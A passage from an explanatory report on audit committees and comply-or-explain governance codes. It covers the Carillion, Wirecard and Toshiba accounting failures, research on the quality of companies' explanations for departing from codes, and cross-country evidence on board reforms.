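Compliance figures show how many companies have the audit committee a code recommends, but not whether those committees would notice false accounts. Three well-documented failures show how a committee can miss them. Carillion, a British construction company, went into liquidation in January 2018. Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for insolvency in June 2020. Toshiba, a Japanese electronics and engineering group, survived, but in 2015 investigators found that it had inflated its profits for years.

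These cases are known because the misreporting came to light, so they can show some of the ways each system fails but not how often it fails. Estimating the failure rate would also require data on companies whose audit committees had errors corrected before publication, and outsiders rarely hear about those. American companies have misreported under a mandate too. Enron was listed on the New York Stock Exchange, which already required independent audit committees. In 2021, long after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the food company Kraft Heinz paid $62 million to settle SEC charges over misreported costs.

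### Carillion: a committee that saw the wrong reports

Carillion had an audit committee, as the UK's binding rule required. Its 2016 annual report listed "strong governance" among the company's key strengths. The Chartered Governance Institute, which quotes the line, found much of the report's wording conventional.

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2026) censured Carillion for market manipulation, publishing misleading information, inadequate controls and a lack of integrity. None of the four breaches concerned the audit committee's membership or Carillion's reporting against the Code. The FCA would have fined the company £37.9 million if it had had the money to pay.

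Carillion's accounts went wrong in its UK construction division. A builder records revenue as work proceeds, and can include claims the client has not yet agreed to pay. If a builder expected to lose money on a contract overall, the accounting standard then in force required it to record the whole expected loss at once. Profit therefore depended heavily on estimates, which were supposed to come from the people running each project.

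At Carillion, senior executives set profit targets that the division could not meet honestly. Staff closed the gap with "management adjustments", amounts added to the project teams' estimates. These had reached about £245 million by the end of 2016, although Carillion's written policy prohibited arbitrary adjustments. The FCA compared the teams' estimates for four large projects with the company's forecasts. The figures are from December 2016, except those for the Midland Metropolitan Hospital, which are from April 2017.

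| Project | Estimate by the people running it | Carillion's forecast | Provision in July 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Liverpool University Hospital | £21m loss | £13.6m profit | £68m |
| Battersea Power Station | £25m loss | About £10m profit | £38m |
| Aberdeen Western Peripheral Route | £78m loss | £10m loss | £86m |
| Midland Metropolitan Hospital | £15.7m loss | £17.7m profit | £48m |

Three executives knew about the gap: Richard Howson, the chief executive; Richard Adam, the finance director until the end of 2016; and Zafar Khan, Adam's successor. In October 2016 the division sent Howson and Adam a report warning that it would probably fail to recover £173 million of disputed payments. The audit committee never saw that report. The committee received one that showed £42 million to £44 million of revenue not yet agreed with clients, and another that, on Adam's instructions, matched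 the budget.

The committee met on 23 February 2017 to review the 2016 accounts. Khan's paper for the meeting listed the claims Carillion had to win and the savings it had to make, but did not assess how likely either was. It proposed a provision of about £17 million for the division. One member said that the projects were complex and that it was difficult to second-guess management's judgements. A week later Carillion published an underlying profit of £178 million under the heading "Performance in line with expectations".

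The papers contained some clues. Khan's report included a £30 million claim against the client on the Aberdeen road, but the attached schedule valued the same item at nil. Khan also admitted at the meeting that the divisions did not fill in the schedule consistently. Two board members had already complained in January that they lacked a clear picture of recent trading.

In May the directors learned that staff had hidden part of some claims by using them to reduce reported costs. If a project was claiming £8 million from a client, for example, it might show £5 million as revenue and subtract the other £3 million from its costs. The auditors examined the claims recorded as revenue, so they saw only the £5 million. One employee wrote in an email that the team could not otherwise write a paper "that would get through audit".

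An internal investigation found £102 million of these entries, and the board heard about them on 9 May. Management then defended the 2016 figures by increasing the value of some claims and adding others that it said it had in mind at the year-end but had not recorded. On 23 May the board accepted that the accounts did not need restating.

Seven weeks later, after a review of 58 contracts, the audit committee recommended a provision of £845 million. The provision effectively wiped out six years of profits, and the shares lost 70% of their value in the three days after the announcement.

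The audit committee's share of the blame is debatable. In the House of Commons' *Carillion* (2018), two select committees concluded that the non-executive directors "failed to scrutinise or challenge reckless executives". The FCA, which had the internal reports, found that the executives' silence had hampered the board and the audit committee. Both findings can be true. Before May the audit committee could not have known the figures in the table, although it could have asked to hear from the people running the four projects. Lack of information is a weaker excuse after 9 May, when the directors knew that staff had disguised claims but still accepted management's account of the year-end.

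The FCA states in its *Final Notice* (2026) to Khan that the findings are its own, and no court has made findings on them. Howson disputed many of them but later dropped his legal challenge, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Former chief executive of Carillion plc drops legal challenge*.

Carillion's auditor, KPMG, identified a possible exposure of more than £250 million on the riskiest contracts but accepted total provisions of £50.1 million, according to the Financial Reporting Council's *Summary of Findings in Decision 1*. The possible exposure should have alarmed KPMG, and private meetings between an audit committee and its auditor are meant to bring out such figures. Bloomberg's *UK FCA Fines Two Former Finance Directors of Carillion* (2026) reports that KPMG was fined a record £21 million.

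ACCA's *Carillion's collapse* (2018) notes that the company's 2016 accounts contained hardly any hint of trouble and that its annual meeting on 3 May 2017 passed without adverse comment. On the same day, directors were telling each other that there were "too many problem contracts". The parliamentary committees found that shareholders lacked reliable information and mostly sold their shares instead of trying to influence the board. A comply-or-explain statement covers a company's governance arrangements, and nothing in Carillion's arrangements indicated the problems with its Liverpool hospital contract.

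The collapse led to the Minimum Standard for audit committees, but the government abandoned the bill that would have given such standards legal force. The change most relevant to Carillion may be Provision 29 of the Code, under which boards now declare whether their material controls worked. Carillion's directors could not have made that declaration honestly without finding out whether anyone followed the policy against arbitrary adjustments.

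The people who prepared and audited Carillion's accounts have been sanctioned. In *Findings in relation to Mr Adam and Mr Khan* (2026), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) announced recommended exclusions from their professional body of 15 years for Adam and 10 years for Khan. Both admitted recklessness, but the FRC made no finding of dishonesty. It also sanctioned three unnamed accountants and then closed its Carillion investigations.

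### Wirecard: a departure in plain sight

Wirecard was in the DAX, Germany's index of leading companies, when it collapsed. It had inflated its balance sheet by roughly €2 billion, according to *Wirecard Accounting Scandal Prompts Germany to Act on Financial Market Integrity* (Gatti and Römer, 2021). It had no audit committee for most of its time as a listed company.

This was legal because Germany had used the EU option that lets the full board do the audit committee's work, so a supervisory board could decide whether to form one. The German Corporate Governance Code recommended an audit committee, and a company without one had to disclose the departure in an annual declaration under section 161 of the Stock Corporation Act.

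Wirecard's *Statement of compliance with the German Corporate Governance Code* (2019) says the company had disclosed the previous year that it departed from the code by having no audit committee. It explains that the supervisory board had five members until the end of June 2018 and, because it was relatively small, "did not find it appropriate to form any committees". Shareholders enlarged the board to six in 2018. After what the company called an induction phase, the board set up an audit committee in the first quarter of 2019.

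Wirecard's explanation cited the size of its board, so it was a little better than pure boilerplate, but any company with a five-member board could have used it unchanged. Wirecard did not describe how five people were overseeing the accounts of a fast-growing international payments business, or what risks the arrangement carried. It could also change the size of its board, as it did in 2018, so it was explaining one governance choice by citing another.

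The same statement disclosed a second departure from the German code, which recommended publishing annual accounts within 90 days. Wirecard kept to the legal limit of four months because its management "considers this time regime appropriate". This explanation was boilerplate, and the company used the same sentence the following year.

The new committee brought a third departure from the code, which recommended that the chair of the supervisory board not also chair the audit committee. Wulf Matthias did both. In March 2019 Wirecard attributed this to his "special expertise and experience" and gave no end date. Ten months later, Wirecard's *Statement of Compliance with the German Corporate Governance Code* (2020) gave investors a different explanation, describing the same appointment as an interim arrangement for a few months.

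Thomas Eichelmann, a former finance director of the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, took over Wirecard's audit committee in 2019. That October, after the *Financial Times* published allegations about the company's accounts, Wirecard (2019) announced that KPMG would carry out a special investigation and answer only to the supervisory board. Eichelmann was to support the investigation from Wirecard's side.

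When Matthias resigned in January 2020, Eichelmann became chair of the supervisory board while still chairing the audit committee. Wirecard again declared its departure from the code, and this time its explanation was specific, giving the date, naming the people and arguing that the audit committee should not change its chair during the annual audit and the KPMG investigation. The explanation would do fairly well on the FRC's later checklist for good explanations, but Wirecard filed for insolvency five months after publishing it.

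In the meantime, Wirecard told investors that KPMG had so far found no evidence of balance sheet manipulation. The company had an audit committee with an experienced chair, and a special investigation was under way, but neither prevented it from reassuring the market.

It is therefore uncertain whether an earlier committee would have exposed the fraud. The policy briefing *What are the wider supervisory implications of the Wirecard case?*, written for the European Parliament, concludes that all five lines of defence failed in some way, including the internal controls, the supervisory board and the external audit. A narrower but still substantial objection to comply or explain is that Wirecard gave a weak reason for lacking a basic safeguard, and no authority had the power to reject it. Investors could have read the declaration and pressed for a committee sooner, but Wirecard did not form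 one until 2019.

DSW, a German shareholders' association, told the European Parliament afterwards that Wirecard had not met even the minimum requirements for effective supervision. Baker Tilly (2021) lists many departures from the code, including the company's failure to name a financial expert.

### Germany makes the committee compulsory

Germany replaced the recommendation with a legal duty within about a year of Wirecard's insolvency filing. According to Baker Tilly's timeline, two ministries published a draft of the Act on Strengthening Financial Market Integrity (FISG) in October 2020, four months after the filing. Parliament passed the act in May 2021, and it took effect on 1 July.

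Under the new section 107(4) of the Stock Corporation Act, every public-interest entity must have an audit committee. The law firm Oppenhoff (2021) dates this duty from 1 July 2021, while CMS (2021) dates it from 1 January 2022. If a supervisory board has only three members, it counts as the audit committee. A larger board must form one, so a board of five could no longer use Wirecard's explanation for not having one.

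The penalty also changed. Previously, a company without an audit committee only had to publish a reason. BDO explains that the court that keeps the company register now imposes a coercive fine to make the company comply. Shareholders don't have to find the problem or object to it.

BDO also notes that most companies already had a committee. The new duty therefore mattered mainly to the minority that had chosen not to have one. Some of those companies may have had good reasons, but the law now applies the same requirement to a small, well-run insurer with five supervisory board members as to Wirecard, regardless of those reasons.

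The FISG also changed what a committee needs in order to work:

- It must include at least two financial experts, as Gibson Dunn's *Consequences of Wirecard Scandal* (2021) reports. This applies to supervisory board elections from July 2021, and companies did not have to replace members already in office.
- It must monitor the quality of the audit as well as the auditor's selection and independence.
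- Each member can obtain information directly from the heads of the central departments responsible for the committee's subjects.

The German right to information addresses a weakness that Carillion had shown in Britain. A committee that hears only from the finance director cannot easily tell when the finance director is leaving something out. But members make their requests through the committee's chair, under the provision quoted in Pohlmann & Company's *FISG's objective is to prevent Wirecard 2.0*, and the right helps only if somebody thinks to ask. DSW had wanted the law to require regular reports to the committee from internal control, risk management and internal audit, which would have arrived even if no member was suspicious.

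### Toshiba: a former finance director in the chair

At Toshiba, members of the audit committee did ask, and their chair did not act on the requests.

Toshiba had a three-committee board, a structure for which Japanese law required most audit committee members to be outside directors. The company had a reputation as a leader in formal governance, according to the nippon.com article *Corporate Governance*. Four of its 16 directors came from outside the company (Governance for Stakeholders, 2021).

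The audit committee did not discover the false accounts. *Impact of Toshiba's Fraudulent Accounting*, also from nippon.com, traces the discovery to early 2015, when Japan's securities watchdog began examining the group's infrastructure business. Toshiba set up an internal inquiry. According to Goodwin, its members included the company's chairman and a member of the audit committee, both of whom had been responsible for overseeing the business under investigation. In May the company replaced the inquiry with a panel of outside lawyers and accountants led by Koichi Ueda, a former senior prosecutor.

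The panel reported on 20 July that Toshiba had overstated its operating profit by ¥151.8 billion ($1.22 billion). *Toshiba just lost its CEO to a huge accounting scandal* (Smith, 2015) gives the period as since 2008. The company's own correction was larger, reducing pretax income for April 2008 to December 2014 by ¥224.8 billion. The two totals measure different kinds of profit, so the difference does not by itself show that the panel missed something.

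Toshiba's president and his predecessor both knew about the overstatement. The panel described a corporate culture that "avoided going against superiors' wishes" (Ritsuko Ando, Reuters).

The panel also criticised the audit committee. According to Glass Lewis' *What, if anything, does Toshiba's accounting scandal tell us*, the panel found that the chair, Toshiba's former finance director, did not act on other members' repeated requests for a review of certain accounting treatments, and that too few members knew enough about finance and accounting. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on voting, presumes that the chair knew about the irregularities.

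These two weaknesses made each other worse, because members who knew little about accounting had to rely on a colleague who understood the figures but had reason not to re-examine them. The invented company Kurohama, whose former finance director is one of its kansayaku, faces the same danger. At Toshiba, the insider also controlled what the committee examined.

Toshiba had a reasonable case for appointing him to the committee. JURIST's *The Toshiba Corporate Governance Scandal* (2015) describes the company's approach as an attempt to combine former insiders' knowledge with independent directors, and a former finance director knows the business far better than most independent directors do. The mistake was to make him chair, because a knowledgeable insider can help a committee as an ordinary member, without deciding which questions it pursues.

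Under the EU's Article 39, he would have had to be independent to chair the committee, unless the member state had waived the requirement. The SEC's Rule 10A-3 might not have excluded him, because it allows a fixed pension for past service, but an exchange's own rules can be stricter.

Toshiba's audit committee failed even though the law dictated what kind of committee the company needed and Toshiba appears to have complied. Japan's Corporate Governance Code took effect only on 1 June 2015, seven weeks before the panel reported, so the code could not have caused the failure and was not a response to it.

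In June, Toshiba proposed to reappoint all 16 directors, but half of them resigned after the panel's report. Goodwin reports that the company investigated 98 people and later sued former executives.

The rules on audit committees changed much less. Later versions of the Code raised the recommended number of independent directors, which gives insiders less weight on the full board. But a Japanese company can still appoint its former finance director to chair the audit committee without explaining why.

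## How informative companies' explanations are

Wirecard explained its lack of an audit committee with a reason that any company with a five-member board could have given. Researchers have read thousands of explanations from European companies to find out how common such generic reasons are.

Reporting against a code can go wrong in three ways. A company may disclose a departure without giving a reason, give a reason from which investors learn nothing about the company, or claim to comply when it does not. Most studies start from the departures that companies disclose, so they measure missing and boilerplate explanations fairly well but rarely detect false claims of compliance.

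### What British companies wrote

In *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2005), Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno followed 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350 from the end of 1998 to mid-2004. They looked at eight provisions of the code then in force, including one that recommended an audit committee of at least three non-executive directors, most of them independent. Across 1,286 annual reports, companies made 10,288 decisions to comply with a provision or depart from it, and they departed in 1,576 of them.

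The researchers sorted the departures by whether the company gave no explanation, a general one or a specific one. A specific explanation had to contain verifiable facts about the company's own circumstances. The researchers did not judge whether the reasons made business sense, so they call their count of good explanations optimistic.

Companies gave no explanation for 17% of departures from the code, although it required one. They gave a general explanation for about six in ten departures and a specific one for about two in ten.

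Two companies without a senior independent director gave explanations that differed in how informative they were. In 1999 the board of Reuters considered the appointment "unnecessary at present". In 1998 BBA had explained that three non-executive directors had joined within the past 12 months and that the new board needed time to settle before it chose one of them. Investors could check BBA's account and ask again the following year, but Reuters' answer gave them little to check or follow up.

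Most companies repeated the same explanation every year until they switched to compliance. The share of specific explanations rose after 2001, but companies with poor explanations were also switching to compliance faster than the others, so the share could have risen without any company writing a better explanation. The journal version, *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), also reports both rising compliance and frequent standard explanations.

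Companies explained departures from the audit committee provisions comparatively well. They gave explanations for more than 90% of them, and specific explanations clearly outnumbered missing ones. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues used the ratio of specific to missing explanations to measure how valuable the freedom to depart was. By that measure, it was more valuable for audit committees than for the provisions on how many directors should be non-executive or independent, which the researchers thought could become compulsory with little loss. But the ratio leaves out general explanations, which were still the most common kind for audit committees.

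Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, used a more detailed scheme. They read the 2004/5 and 2011/12 reports of FTSE 350 companies, excluding investment trusts and companies that claimed full compliance. The 204 companies that disclosed departures in 2004/5 gave 438 explanations, and the 125 that did so in 2011/12 gave 208.

| Study and period | None or inadequate | General | Specific |
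|---|---|---|---|
| Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, 1998–2004 | About 20% | About 60% | About 20% |
| Shrives and Brennan, 2004/5 | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Shrives and Brennan, 2011/12 | 27% | 33% | 40% |

The increase from 20% to 45% probably comes largely from differences in how the studies coded explanations. Shrives and Brennan also wanted reasons relevant to the company, but they gave directors' names and years of service as examples of specific detail. They grouped missing explanations with those that identified the provision but gave no reason for departing from it. The two studies also covered different provisions.

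Comparing Shrives and Brennan's own figures across their two periods is safer. The average explanation grew from 74 to 87 words, but the share of explanations that were specific fell slightly. Among the largest 100 companies, that share rose from 39% to 51%, which could be chance. Among the next 250, it fell from 47% to 35%, a statistically significant change. Some companies were complying by the end of the year and saw no need to explain why they hadn't been earlier.

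Shrives and Brennan also ran 32 explanations through Turnitin, which universities use to detect plagiarism. All came from companies where one person was both chair and chief executive. Twelve partly matched other companies' explanations, but the shared wording came mainly from the Code. More than a third matched student essays, apparently because students had used the explanations in assignments. The test was small, but it suggests that companies can produce boilerplate without copying each other.

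These percentages are too old to apply to British companies today, but some companies still give the same type of explanation. In its March 2026 guidance, the FRC quotes a company whose directors had "determined" that their chair "continues to lead the Board effectively", which gives investors no more information than Reuters did in 1999. The FRC chose its examples to illustrate a problem, so they do not show how common it is.

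### Whether investors care about the reasons

*Taking a Horse to Water?*, by Buchanan, Chai and Deakin, describes a 2006 study by MacNeil and Li of 18 FTSE 100 companies that repeatedly departed from the code. MacNeil and Li found that investors tolerated departures more readily when the share price had done well. They argued that investors were judging this performance rather than the explanations, and suggested that "comply or perform" described the system better than "comply or explain".

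MacNeil and Li did not claim that good performance causes companies to depart from a code. Their sample was small, and Shrives and Brennan note that MacNeil and Li did not analyse the explanations systematically. Successful companies may have had better reasons for departing.

That seems unlikely for the supermarket chain Morrisons, which had no non-executive directors and no audit committee in 2004. It reported that the board "as a whole regularly monitors internal controls" and kept up a professional relationship with the auditors. Morrisons thus described what it did instead of having a committee, but gave no reason for not having one. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that shareholders apparently did not object while the company was doing well.

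In July 2004, after taking over its rival Safeway, Morrisons issued the first profit warning in its history, and three more soon followed. Shareholders then pressed for change. The company appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more independent ones by September. Its explanation for not complying with the code had been just as weak before the profit warnings, so it is unlikely to have prompted the pressure.

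Some companies thought explaining could even count against them. In a letter to the *Financial Times* in 2005, the chairman of the publisher Informa complained that some shareholder organisations ignored explanations, and that a company might face criticism for not complying with every provision. If boards generally believed this, they had little reason to spend time on a good explanation.

### Results from other European countries

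In 2009, the consultancy RiskMetrics carried out the broadest study, for the European Commission. Researchers assessed compliance and explanations at 270 listed companies in 18 member states, and surveyed shareholders, directors' institutes and business associations, according to Guberna's *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance*. Klaus (2015) reports that they found companies had not sufficiently explained over 60% of their departures.

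Keay (2014), in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes*, notes that the study placed the UK among the top four countries for disclosure. The British regulator, the FRC, then informally checked about 60 annual reports. It concluded in *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) that only a minority of explanations were "rather perfunctory".

Shrives and Brennan classed 60% of explanations from almost the same period as either general or inadequate, a harsher assessment than the FRC's. Both results can be right if the FRC accepted general reasons. But Shrives and Brennan published their categories, so other researchers can repeat their count.

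In a 2013 article, Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts analysed the kinds of argument used in 715 explanations that German and British companies had published in 2006. According to Shrives and Brennan, the article sorts them into 12 categories in three groups: deficient explanations, explanations based on the company's context, and principled justifications. A company that objects to a recommendation itself can therefore count as having given a proper reason, although its argument is not specific to the company.

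Wirecard's argument about its five-member board would probably fall in the context group under the Seidl scheme, because board size is a fact about the company. A coder looking for detail might classify the same argument as general.

Hooghiemstra (2012) scored Dutch companies' explanations for departing from the Dutch governance code, using 331 annual observations between 2005 and 2009. Companies received one point for no explanation, two for a generic one and four for a specific one. Those with weaker boards, more debt, more dispersed shareholders or fewer financial analysts following them scored lower.

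This result is awkward for comply or explain, which depends on outsiders reading the explanations. Companies with few analysts have fewer expert readers, and where ownership is dispersed, no single shareholder gains much from complaining. The findings are correlations, so they do not prove that more analysts would lead companies to write better explanations. Giving a specific explanation four points is also a judgement, and a different scale might change the results.

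Companies may also depart from a code when disclosure would embarrass them. Andres and Theissen (2008) studied 150 German listed companies in 2002 and 2003, when the German code recommended that each company publish its executives' individual pay. Companies that paid their executives more than average were less likely to follow the recommendation.

### Scoring one explanation

Shrives and Brennan's scheme has seven characteristics, and it is detailed enough to apply to a single explanation. Suppose that the consultant has left the audit committee of Halden, the invented company from earlier sections, and that the chair of the board has taken the empty seat. Halden is in the FTSE 350. The two remaining members are independent and one of them chairs the committee, so Halden meets the binding British rule. But Provision 24 of the UK Code recommends that the chair of the board stay off the committee.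 In the middle of its governance report, Halden writes:

> During the year the Chair of the Board was also a member of the Audit Committee. This is considered to be appropriate in view of her significant financial experience.

A better version goes at the start of the report:

> We do not comply with Provision 24, because the chair of our board, Ruth Lind, sits on the audit committee. She joined it on 3 March, when one of its three members left. We chose her because she ran the finance team at a furniture chain for nine years. Neither of the other members has had to value stock, which makes up a third of our assets. Because she meets our chief executive every week, there is a risk that she may find it hard to doubt figures they have already discussed. She therefore gives the committee her view on stock but does not vote on it. The other two members also meet the auditors twice a year without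 her. We are looking for a new member and expect Ms Lind to leave the committee by 30 September.

Part of the scheme is arithmetic. It measures readability with the Flesch score, where a higher number means easier text:

Flesch score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The first version has 29 words, 2 sentences and 48 syllables, which gives a score of about 52. The second has 135 words, 8 sentences and 179 syllables, and scores about 78.

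| Characteristic | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Middle of the governance report | Start |
| Comprehensiveness | Describes the departure but omits the provision number | Gives both together |
| Originality | Another company could print it unchanged | Only Halden could print it |
| Length | 29 words, "too brief" | 135 words, the best band |
| Complexity | Flesch score of 52; one of two sentences passive | Flesch score of 78; no passive sentences |
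| Specificity | General | Specific |
| Attestation | Auditor raises no concern | Auditor raises no concern |

Shrives and Brennan set no pass mark, but the second version falls in the best category wherever their scheme ranks the categories. It is also easier to read than any of the 646 real explanations they analysed, the most readable of which scored 65.5.

The first version scores surprisingly well on readability. Only about 2% of the real explanations from 2011/12 scored 50 or more. Halden's sentence is easy to read because it contains so little information, so it would rank among the best in a study that measured only readability.

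The scheme also does not require an explanation to include a risk, a remedy or an end date, which come from the FRC's 2026 checklist. Halden could still have earned the "specific" label without them by giving Ms Lind's name, the date she joined and her nine years in finance.

The auditor's row is the same for both versions because auditors do not review the reasons. Shrives and Brennan found no audit report that raised a concern about compliance in either period, and they call the auditors' review a symbolic exercise. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because auditors had to report a departure only if the company had not properly disclosed it. More worryingly, the auditors of six companies in 2004/5 referred to the seven provisions they had to review under the previous code, although the new code required them to review nine.

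None of the seven characteristics tests whether an explanation is true. The second version would get the same score even if Ms Lind had in fact voted on the stock figures.

### Compliance as routine in Japan

Buchanan and colleagues found that some companies in Japan hardly considered explaining instead of complying. They interviewed representatives of 24 organisations, including investors, companies and ministries, between April 2016 and October 2017, soon after the country's first code took effect.

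They describe a "compliance machine" at a large company, in which administrative staff compared each item of the code with current practice and told the board what to change. This made boards take the code seriously, and it also made compliance the normal result, because the staff were used to mandatory rules. Officials at the Tokyo Stock Exchange recalled that companies kept asking them for the right answer.

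One executive thought that an investor with shares in 1,000 companies probably screens them mechanically, so a company gains nothing by thinking hard about a principle and letting its compliance rate drop to 90%. One investor described the code as "quasi-hard law".

Some companies did explain. The exchange sorted 8,142 explanations that companies had in place in July 2017:

| Type of explanation | Share |
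|---|---|
| No plan to comply, because of specific circumstances | 39.9% |
| Considering whether to comply | 35.6% |
| No plan to comply, because of alternative measures | 15.0% |
| Will comply, with no date | 8.0% |
| Will comply, with a date | 1.5% |

The share citing specific circumstances had risen from 31.2% seven months earlier, which may mean that more companies were asking whether a principle suited them. But the exchange sorted the explanations by type and did not grade their quality, so a vague reference to circumstances could fall into the first row. More than a third of the explanations said only that the company was still considering what to do.

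Later interviews suggest that companies explain more when a code's provisions are difficult to meet. For *Japan's Corporate Governance Code 2015–2021*, Buchanan interviewed six listed companies in 2020 and early 2021, after the code had been revised to call for specific steps such as planning who would succeed the chief executive. The head of legal at one smaller company said that it had first tried to comply wherever it could, but had "shifted from comply towards explain" as it studied the revision. Its chief executive saw no problem with that, because the company had few specialist staff.

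Six companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the pandemic cut short a larger project. Buchanan adds that managers who agree to discuss the code tend to accept it, so the interviews may understate how many companies comply only on paper.

*Has Japan's corporate governance reform reached a turning point?* (2024) argues that the 2021 revision made it difficult for all but the most determined boards to explain rather than comply, because it linked many requirements to the new Prime Market. The 2026 revision instead encourages companies to explain, but the interviews took place before it and cannot show whether companies have changed their habits.

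### False claims of compliance

Shrives and Brennan excluded companies that claimed full compliance, because such companies give no explanations. This removed 68 of 273 companies in the first period and 143 of 269, more than half, in the second (2011/12). The excluded companies include any that falsely claimed full compliance.

False claims of compliance could distort the results. If a company with a poor explanation stops disclosing its departure and claims to comply, it leaves the sample and the average quality of the remaining explanations rises. A study that counts only disclosed departures would show improvement in both compliance and quality, although the company had become less honest. Shrives and Brennan warn that pressure to comply may produce such claims.

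A survey by Japan's economy ministry, published in February 2018, gives rare evidence of how many companies formally comply with the code but depart from it in practice. Of the 941 listed companies that replied, 28% admitted doing so, Buchanan and colleagues report. The true share may be higher, since a company that misleads investors may also mislead a ministry. But the figure probably includes both serious cases and minor ones, such as a policy that a company had adopted but not fully carried out.

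One manager told the researchers that "no one would know" if a company worked only on the 11 of the code's 73 items that called for disclosure, claimed full compliance and kept quiet about the rest.

Outsiders can detect a false claim about who sits on an audit committee more easily than one about how the committee works, so false claims become harder to find as codes move from membership to how committees work. Anyone can read in an annual report that a committee has two members instead of three, or that the chair of the board sits on it, but the report doesn't show whether the committee questioned the auditor about a difficult estimate.

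Some compliance statements are too vague to be clearly false. The FRC quotes companies that claimed to comply in full "other than where expressly stated below". Readers often had to search the rest of the company's report to find the departure.

### The case for a regulator that checks

Keay examines whether the UK should keep relying on shareholders and markets to judge companies' explanations, or give a regulator the power to decide whether companies comply and whether their explanations are good enough.

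The case for a regulator starts from the fact that dissatisfied shareholders can do little. Keay points out that shareholders who sell a large block of shares may lose a substantial amount, and that voting against the board achieves little without allies. For a small shareholder, monitoring the company may cost more than it is worth. Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf need a court's permission, which is hard to get. The evidence on Morrisons and on Dutch companies strengthens this case, because it suggests that explanations get the least attention where they are most needed.

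A regulator with this power could start with persuasion and turn to penalties such as fines only if that failed. Keay refers to this approach as the enforcement pyramid, an idea from Ayres and Braithwaite's work on regulation.

The main objection to having a regulator check companies' explanations is that it would turn the code into a rule. If a regulator can reject a company's reasons, companies will learn which reasons it accepts and use only those. The accepted reasons then become a list of exemptions, much like the SEC's list for foreign companies, and a company in an unforeseen situation loses the freedom that comply or explain was supposed to give it. The FRC has long opposed such checks.

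This objection is much weaker against a regulator that checks only whether a company has given a reason than against one that judges whether the reason is good. Shrives and Brennan propose that auditors or the FRC carry out such a basic check. Each company would publish a table showing the provision, a summary of it, the company's own reason for departing from it, how its alternative still ensures good governance, and whether it intends to comply later. Halden's first version would fail this check without anyone having to decide whether Ms Lind belongs on the committee.

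Sweden's code requires companies to name any rule they don't follow, give the reason and describe what they do instead. When the European Commission asked whether this could be a model for the EU, the FRC replied that the British code arguably went further. Shrives and Brennan doubt that, because British companies often named the rule without giving a reason or describing an alternative.

Companies could learn to fill in such a table with boilerplate, and a checker would then need some judgement to reject uninformative reasons. But it takes less judgement to decide that "significant financial experience" could describe directors at hundreds of companies than to decide that Halden chose the wrong person.

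The Japanese interviews also weaken the objection. Companies there treated the code almost as law, although nobody was responsible for approving their explanations. Leaving out the regulator does not keep a code flexible if companies believe that investors count departures from it. If a regulator publicly accepted well-argued departures, boards might be more willing to make them.

Checking explanations would still miss companies that falsely claim to comply, so someone would also have to examine companies that report no departures. One possible method is to monitor all listed companies in rotation, as the Stockholm Stock Exchange does, according to Board Agenda.

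A more radical proposal would no longer let companies simply say that they comply. In *From principles to prosperity*, published by Britain's Institute of Directors, a former supporter of comply or explain who once worked at the fund manager Standard Life Investments argues that the approach has passed its "sell-by date". Large index funds own shares in thousands of companies and have few staff to talk to them, so a company that departs from the Code takes a risk for little benefit. The proposed replacement, "apply and explain", would require every company to describe its governance by reference to the Code's principles, though this would give the index funds even more explanations to read.

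## What cross-country studies say about mandates and codes

Studies of the explanations companies give for not following a code cover only companies under a code, so they cannot show whether a mandate would have worked better. Showing that requires a comparison between countries. The table compares the four systems on the five questions from the first section.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Japan |
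|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is bound?** | Companies listed on a US exchange, with exceptions for foreign ones | Listed EU companies, banks and insurers | Companies listed in London | Companies listed in Tokyo |
| **What is required?** | A committee whose members are all independent | An independent majority and chair, unless the member state waives this | An independent majority and chair by binding rule; full independence by code | A statutory audit body with outsiders in at least half of the seats |
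| **Is departure allowed?** | Only under exemptions in the rule | From the national code, with reasons | From the Code, with reasons | From the Code, with reasons |
| **Who checks?** | The exchange | National authorities; the auditor checks only that explanations are present | The auditor, in part; the FRC samples 100 reports a year; shareholders judge the reasons | The exchange; investors judge the reasons |
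| **What follows a breach?** | Delisting, after a chance to cure the defect | Fines, and bans for individuals | Regulatory action for breaking a binding rule; at most shareholder pressure for a weak reason | Exchange measures, such as a public announcement, for neither complying nor explaining |

In all four systems, nearly every listed company has an audit committee or an equivalent body. Each also sets a legal minimum and requires some disclosure. Even the American system requires disclosure when a company relies on certain exemptions.

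The systems differ most over whether a company may depart from the rule, who checks its reasons and what the penalty is for a breach. An American company can be delisted if a member of its audit committee also works for it as a consultant, while a British company need only publish its reason for the arrangement. Sturm (2016), in *Corporate Governance in the EU and U.S.*, compared American rules with the British and German codes and saw no disadvantage in how well the codes could be enforced. In 2021, after the Wirecard accounting scandal, Germany made audit committees compulsory.

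### Forty-one countries in two groups

Much of the later research builds on Fauver, Hung and colleagues (2017). *Board reforms and firm value* examines whether companies in 41 countries became more valuable after board reforms. The reforms included both mandates and comply-or-explain codes.

The measure of value is Tobin's q, which compares what investors think a company is worth with the value of its assets in the accounts:

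q = (market value of shares + book value of assets − book value of equity) ÷ book value of assets

Suppose Halden's accounts show assets of £100 million and book equity of £60 million, and its shares are worth £110 million in total at the market price. Its q is (110 + 100 − 60) ÷ 100, or 1.5. If a reform makes investors trust Halden's board more, its share price and q should both rise.

Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to boards, so the researchers used difference-in-differences. They took the change in q at companies in a reforming country and subtracted the change over the same years at companies elsewhere. The result is the estimated effect of the reform, provided that q would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

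Fauver and colleagues found that reforms raised company value, and that codes raised it more than mandates did. The gains came from provisions on the independence of boards and audit committees, not from separating the roles of chair and chief executive.

An earlier working paper, Fauver, Hung and colleagues' *Board Reforms and Firm Value* (2015), gives more detail, although its figures differ from the published ones. It covers 32,656 companies between 1990 and 2012, with an average q of 1.65. The table shows its estimates of how much each country's main reform changed q. The last two rows split the countries by the strength of their rule of law.

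| | Codes (22 countries) | Mandates (19 countries) |
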